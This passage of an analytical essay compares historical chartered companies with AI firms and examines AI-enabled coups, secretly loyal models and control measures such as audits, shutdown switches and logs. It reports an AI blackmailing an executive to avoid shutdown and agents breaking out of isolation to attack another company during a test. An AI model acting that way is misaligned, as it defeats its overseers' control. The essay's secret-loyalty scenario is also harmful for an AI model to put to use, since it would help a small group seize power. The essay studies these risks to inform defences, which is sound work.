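The opposite view is that delegated power makes the division unsound. In 1576 the French jurist Jean Bodin wrote that a ruler could not share the marks of sovereignty with his subjects. European rulers went on sharing them with companies, towns and ship captains for another two centuries. As late as 1772, William Bolts, a critic of the East India Company, complained about "a body of mere traders with unlimited sovereign authority". Srivastava shows that the British state began to insist on undivided sovereignty partly because the Company had started to claim sovereign power as its own right. The modern division therefore took shape largely after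 the conquest of Banda and the Bengal famine, so it is poorly suited to classifying either of them.

Roes gives another reason to doubt the division between state and private violence. In his account, many people in the Congo used violence for their own ends, including allied chiefs, slave raiders, sentries and individual Europeans. The state made this worse by demanding revenue and tolerating abuse, but neither it nor the companies directed every killing. A sentry who used his rifle to take a villager's food was pursuing his own interests with a weapon the company had given him, so calling the violence either "state" or "private" leaves out part of the explanation.

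The argument against separating company from state is weaker for Farben and Tesch. A contract set out what Farben paid the SS, and the SS had its own guards, commandants and purposes. Carl Krauch worked for the government and Farben at the same time, so the line is blurred in his case. At the camp, however, it was clear enough for judges to ask what Farben's managers had added to the SS's crimes. If the judges had treated company and state as a single body, they could not have asked whether Farben had sought prisoners or merely accepted them.

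So the division explains where the capacity for mass killing came from and fits companies that helped a separate state, but it fails for companies that governed because it allows for only one perpetrator. A better method would record separately who authorised the use of force, who made the decisions that led to a death, who carried them out and who profited. In the case of a hostage who died at an ABIR post, Leopold's state authorised the force, the company's agents made the decisions, the sentries carried them out, and the shareholders and Leopold profited. In the case of a sick prisoner from Monowitz whom the SS gassed at Birkenau, the SS authorised the killing and carried it out, but both the SS and the Farben managers who had asked for a replacement made decisions that led to it.

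## Whether AI firms with obedient systems fit the division between state and private

No AI company governs a territory or commands an army. But one reason people attribute mass killing to states is that states could command large numbers of people, and obedient AI might let a company act on the same scale with a small staff. The argument has four steps:

1. Mass atrocity has needed the cooperation of many people.
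2. Mostly states, or companies with powers from a state, could command so many.
3. Obedient AI could do the work of those people.
4. A company that builds such AI needs no grant from a state to command it.

If every step holds, a private company could commit a mass atrocity without a charter, a concession or an armed partner, something none of the companies in the earlier cases did. History supports the first two steps fairly well. The third is a prediction about technology, and the fourth leaves out most of what a state's grant used to provide.

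### Why people obeyed

People cooperated only partly because they were ordered to. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, explains this in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers facing a coup mostly support whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the generals are behind them. If nobody contradicts them, the claim becomes believable and even soldiers who dislike the new leaders go along with it, so a tenth of an army can win.

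Obedience of this kind can also collapse. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back. An AI system trained to obey one person would keep obeying him even if he seemed likely to lose or the country turned against him.

Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders "a crucial check on power". That check often failed in the historical cases, but losing it altogether could still make atrocities easier to commit.

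Companies could also buy obedience, as the VOC did with its mercenaries and ABIR with its sentries. The state supplied legal cover, weapons, soldiers to put down revolts, and some assurance that no stronger force would interfere. Obedient AI might replace the sentries, but a company would still need a source for everything the state had supplied.

### How large an AI workforce could be

Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a human worker. Working day and night all year, each copy could put in about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

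This estimate assumes that AI will need no more computing operations than a human brain to do the same work. If AI needed a thousand times as many, the same computers would do the work of only 5 to 50 million people. That would still be at least a hundred times the size of the East India Company's army in Bengal.

However, most of these workers would be software. They could assess taxes, sort intercepted phone calls or plan a campaign, but they could not hold a village hostage. Forethought expects robots to do this physical work and cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 with mass production. Davidson and his co-authors accept that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. Software could therefore replace clerks and planners well before robots could replace soldiers.

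Current systems also do not reliably obey. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down during a test, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from each other.

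A soldier who refuses to fire on civilians can protect them, but an AI agent that disobeys by attacking the wrong company does not protect potential victims. At most, such unreliability gives a would-be tyrant a reason to wait before arming AI systems.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI when he wrote the essay *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, expects developers to solve the problem by training highly intelligent systems that follow both the wording and the intent of their instructions and report honestly on what they have done. Such a system would not need to care about humanity, and it could carry out harmful instructions. Barak compares this with cryptography, where researchers solved the basic problem but engineers still make mistakes. If he is right, the recent incidents are a passing stage, and the argument from obedience becomes more relevant as the technology improves.

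### Would a company still need a state?

Forethought describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power. A leader could openly make an institution's AI loyal to himself. Someone could build systems that appear to serve an institution but secretly obey their builder. A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons while everyone else had weaker ones.

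A president can more easily demand open loyalty from AI systems than a company can. As commander-in-chief, he can argue that military robots should follow his orders, and his opponents could not simply install their own software on government equipment. Company leaders, however, have each new model before anyone else, and a president would have to intervene in the company's work to get it first.

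But company leaders would have to hide their plan if they wanted the state's weapons to obey them. In Forethought's scenario, a chief executive replaces his researchers with AI that obeys him and orders it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Those systems pass the loyalty on to their successors, and the army eventually uses some of these successors.

Davidson saw several ways this could fail. Someone might keep a copy of the model and discover the secret loyalty five years later with a new test. Armies would also use hundreds of specialised systems, not one general model, and military contractors would review the designs. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, added that a chief executive who had trained an AI to deceive everyone else should worry that it was deceiving him too. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could run better tests than outsiders, but he agreed that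 a company with this worry would hesitate to push the army to use its systems.

If the plan succeeded, the company would still be using a state's weapons. Leopold knowingly lent his soldiers to ABIR in the Congo, whereas here the state would pay for the army without knowing that a company controlled it.

A company that wanted to do without the state would have to build its own weapons before anyone stopped it. Davidson thinks a small group might manage this with automated factories, but only if the more speculative claims about superintelligent AI are true. The group would also need land, electricity and chips, and the police would have to leave it alone. The last step of the argument is therefore weak. A company can command its own AI without a grant, but to use that AI for violence it would probably need a state's equipment, or at least its inattention.

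Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent and calls the number "very made up". He reached it by imagining two uncertain steps, each with about a 40 per cent chance, which would give 16 per cent. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher because either a company or a president might attempt a coup. The estimate is useful mainly as a sign that someone who has studied the question does not consider the risk negligible.

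A coup is also not a mass atrocity. Many coups are bloodless, and Forethought says only that such a concentration of power "could lead to atrocities". The companies' history suggests one reason it might. Some of them, such as the Hudson's Bay Company, needed local people alive to make money. A ruler whose machines did all the work would lose no income if people died or went on strike. Obedient AI could remove a financial reason for restraint as well as the need for human cooperation. It would not give anyone a motive to kill, but companies have often accepted deaths that cost them little.

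### Whether governments are the greater danger

Barak worries most about governments, which could use AI to replace employees who might leak or disobey. His examples of such employees are Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency; Mark Felt, who helped journalists investigate President Nixon; and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who may have prevented a nuclear war by refusing to follow his instructions. Barak thinks society would have a better chance of keeping its freedoms if companies developed the technology first and people learned to understand it through commercial use.

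He considers a single commercial monopoly "arguably not as risky as an authoritarian government", though he thinks any concentration of power is bad in itself. A company far ahead of its competitors might keep its best models to itself and use them to train new ones. If it had a close rival, it would have to release its best models or lose customers, so outsiders would find out what the models could do.

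Barak is probably right about most present-day companies and governments. An authoritarian government already has police and prisons, while a company has to hire security guards and obey the law. But he compares a company that operates under a government with a government that has nobody above it. Bengal is a fairer comparison, because the East India Company ruled there with little effective supervision, and it was not obviously safer than a state. Commercial development, which Barak prefers, also offers less protection if governments then buy the AI systems, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

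In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei also ranked AI companies just below governments as a risk. After warning about authoritarian governments, he wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". Axios quotes him as reasoning that these companies control large data centres, train the most advanced models, know best how to use them, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. He thought they could use their products to "brainwash" those users and said their governance deserved a lot of scrutiny.

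Amodei's warning is more credible because it was awkward for the head of an AI company to give, as he acknowledged. But such warnings can also help a company look responsible. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of public essays by AI companies' chief executives, argues that the executives admit real risks within a generally optimistic story in which advanced AI is inevitable and their firms are indispensable. In this story, the technology's importance becomes a reason for private companies to have authority over it. This criticism only partly fits Amodei's call for scrutiny, since he invites outsiders to check his company too.

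His example was persuasion, not violence. A company that could influence hundreds of millions of people might weaken the laws and governments that are supposed to control it, making other abuses easier, but it still would not have soldiers.

### The comparison with the East India Company

Allison Stanger, a scholar affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, has compared technology companies with the East India Company since at least 2025. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), she recalls that a private firm once collected taxes, raised armies and administered justice for millions of people. She argues that AI companies are also taking on public functions. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes her view that they are colonising "the accumulated knowledge of the entire human species".

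That may be a serious injustice to the people who produced the knowledge, but taking it does not starve them as taking a harvest would. In an earlier version of the argument, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Stanger compared the Company's gradual takeover of India with the rapid spread through American public life of DOGE, the cost-cutting office led for a time by the technology billionaire Elon Musk. But DOGE was part of the US government and drew its power from the president, so it is better evidence that business leaders can gain influence through a state than that companies can rule without one.

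*The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, compares the East India Company's progress from trade to government with the growing power of AI companies over countries that use foreign AI but cannot inspect, reproduce or realistically refuse it. In the paper's account, these countries first rely on a company's models for technical work. The company then gains the power to set norms, and finally the country loses control over how its people get and use knowledge.

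The first part of the comparison is convincing. The Company also began as a useful trading partner, and governments do find it hard to leave a supplier on which their systems depend. But the Company did not come to rule Bengal just because people depended on its trade. It also had to win battles and obtain the right to collect taxes. The historian William Dalrymple wrote in 2015 that the Company has no exact modern equivalent, since neither Facebook nor Shell has regiments of infantry. The same is true of today's AI companies:

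| | East India Company in Bengal after 1765 | AI company in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | English charter, conquest and a Mughal grant | Ordinary company law and contracts |
| Armed force | About fifty thousand men, by Clive's account | None |
| Main income | Land tax and trade | Customers and investors |
| Justice | Control of civil courts | Terms of use, with disputes in state courts |
| Depends on | Indian officials, soldiers, silver and the British government | Chips, electricity, data centres and state courts |
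| Ways to escape it | Abandoning one's land | Changing supplier, sometimes at great cost |

The chips and electricity matter because other companies and governments control them. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) examines how the chip company Nvidia sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want their own computing power. Nvidia provides the infrastructure, and the country provides land and resources. Nvidia has also lobbied Japan to generate more electricity for AI. The paper compares this with how the oil company Aramco gained access to a country's resources.

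Such deals resemble the old concessions in that a company gains access to land and resources by promising national progress. But ABIR's concession also gave it police powers over the people who lived there. A data centre needs few local workers, Nvidia cannot tax the people who live nearby, and the host government can cut off the centre's electricity.

A modern state could grant a company wider powers. Apolitical, an online network for public servants, reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, named the East India Company as a model for a law allowing "non-human corporations" run by AI agents. The report needs confirmation. Even if it is accurate, permission to form a company without human managers would be a much smaller power than the East India Company's right to raise an army.

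### Private firm, company-state or instrument of a state

An AI company today is best described as a private firm under law. The Microsoft and Anthropic disputes were about contracts, and Anthropic had to ask judges to protect it from the government. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that only a few firms build the most advanced systems, which makes their work "relatively legible to the law". Regulators can watch a few companies more easily than many.

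However, AI regulators may not be able to act quickly enough. In an essay written after Anthropic developed its Mythos model, Amodei said early government action on AI was at least a year behind the technology. The East India Company's supervisors in London had a similar problem because letters took so long to reach Bengal. AI regulators can contact a company immediately, but they may still be writing rules for a system the company has already replaced.

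No current AI company is a company-state, and none would pass Rummel's test for a quasi-state. A company would become a company-state if it gained lasting control of armed machines and used them to govern people, with or without a government's permission.

AI companies are more likely to become instruments of a state. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) lists the ways the United States already controls private arms manufacturers. The government is their main buyer, restricts what they can share with foreigners, places officials in their plants, and can compel them to prioritize its orders. Bostrom thinks companies that develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, may be more vulnerable to a government takeover than arms companies. They could make enormous profits and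 employ few people, so they would have fewer voters to defend them.

If a government used a company's obedient AI to kill people, the usual division between state and private would still apply. The killing would count as state killing, and courts would ask whether the company had knowingly helped, as they did with Tesch.

Bostrom wants to avoid both government ownership and uncontrolled private power. Under his proposal, companies would develop AGI, people and governments around the world could buy their shares, and the host government would set safety rules. The host government could block a dangerous product but would promise not to seize the company. Bostrom calls this arrangement "a kind of dual veto", because neither the company nor the government could easily act alone.

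Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer than a project owned by the US government, which would leave out the 95.8 per cent of the world's population who live elsewhere. Anyone with money to invest could have a say, and governments or charities could buy shares on behalf of people who had none. He acknowledges that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence. Shareholders have also historically been poor guardians of people far away, and investors in the VOC could not have been expected to represent the Bandanese.

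One version of the proposal resembles an old charter. A single company would receive official approval, and the government could subsidise it, suspend competition law for its benefit and restrict its rivals' access to chips. Bostrom does not say whether one company would be better than several, but he sees a case for one because a leader without close competitors could slow down to make its systems safe.

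The promise not to seize the company also has a historical parallel, since early modern investors stayed away from companies when they expected a king to break his word. Bostrom suggests reassuring investors by placing data centres in several countries and giving foreign governments digital keys, so that the data centres run only while enough of those governments keep sending approval. This could prevent the host government from taking over the company, but it could also make it harder for that government to stop the company from doing harm. Much would depend on whether the foreign governments wanted to stop the harm.

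State shareholding also creates a conflict of interest, as it did for Leopold with ABIR. Governments that owned much of an AGI company might be reluctant to block a profitable product. Bostrom would let many countries invest, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent each, so no single government would be in Leopold's position. Still, the proposal would work better if the officials who set the safety rules were not responsible for the state's investment.

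None of the three descriptions fits a company that secretly controls a state's army. On paper, the government would have authorised the force, but an executive would have made the decisions and machines would have carried them out. Recording who authorised, decided, carried out and profited from a killing would describe this better than choosing between "state" and "private". Sentries and soldiers can be guilty of what they do under orders, but nobody can put an obedient AI system on trial, so more of the responsibility would fall on the person who gave the order and on anyone who knowingly built the system to obey it.

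### Systems that can refuse their owners

Rules for companies do little good if a company's AI will break them on an executive's orders. Forethought therefore recommends training AI to follow the law even when a senior leader tells it not to. Barak similarly argues that government AI should put the constitution and other laws before the instructions it is given.

Training an AI system only to obey local law would stop some abuses, but abuses have often been legal. Leopold's decrees made the rubber quota a tax, and the East India Company had a legal right to Bengal's revenue in the year of the famine. A system trained this way might have collected both the rubber and the revenue. Such training offers real protection only when the person giving the orders cannot also write the law or decide what it means.

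Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. This rule could help prevent a coup, but it would not have protected the people of Banda or the Congo, who were not citizens of the Dutch Republic or Belgium. A rule against atrocities has to cover foreigners and colonial subjects too.

Interpreting the law is also difficult. A leader could use AI to write a persuasive legal excuse for an order. If the system deferred to a committee about what the law means, the committee could seize power, and if it relied on its own judgement, it might act on a loophole nobody had noticed. Forethought has no complete solution and recommends testing systems on very many unusual cases.

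Filan worries that AI could follow the law too well. The United States exists because some of Britain's colonies broke away illegally, and he thinks it is sometimes good that people can do this. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of law-following AI might make such changes too hard. The designers of an automated army would have to decide what it should do if California declared independence. But a machine that can decide when to break the law is dangerous in other ways. For weapons, the better rule is probably that the system may refuse an order but may never start a fight on the grounds that the law is wrong.

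Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude that sets out how the company wants the model to behave. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This goes further than a promise by the company's managers, since a model trained to refuse could resist an executive who broke the promise. But Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the model, so it could change both. Forethought also notes that employees of AI companies can use versions with few safeguards. A chief executive who wanted an obedient system could ask for one of those.

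A customer may also reject a system that refuses instructions. The federal appeals court in Washington treated Claude's past refusals as support for the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic. Military commanders have good reasons to want reliable equipment, but a government that buys only AI that never refuses will lose the protection that soldiers sometimes provide by disobeying.

For this reason, people outside the company need to be able to check the system. Forethought recommends independent audits of the model, its training data and its training code, including a specific search for secret loyalties. Davidson suggests that two rival companies could inspect each other's systems. An army could also let one company's AI control a robot and the other company's AI shut the robot down. Someone who wanted to take over the army would then have to corrupt both.

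These checks have weaknesses. An auditor with less capable AI than the company might miss a well-hidden loyalty, and two companies might collude. If the people who train a model can see the audit tests, they can teach it to pass them, so Davidson wants companies to keep the training and audit teams apart. Forethought adds a simpler safeguard, a human-controlled shutdown switch for autonomous weapons that works without the AI's cooperation.

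Records could partly make up for the loss of human witnesses like Tesch's clerks. An AI system might never go to the police, but it could keep a complete log of the orders it receives. If the company held the only copy, an executive could delete it. Forethought recommends sharing logs with several trusted outsiders, and Barak wants the public to be able to use freedom-of-information law to request the instructions given to government AI.
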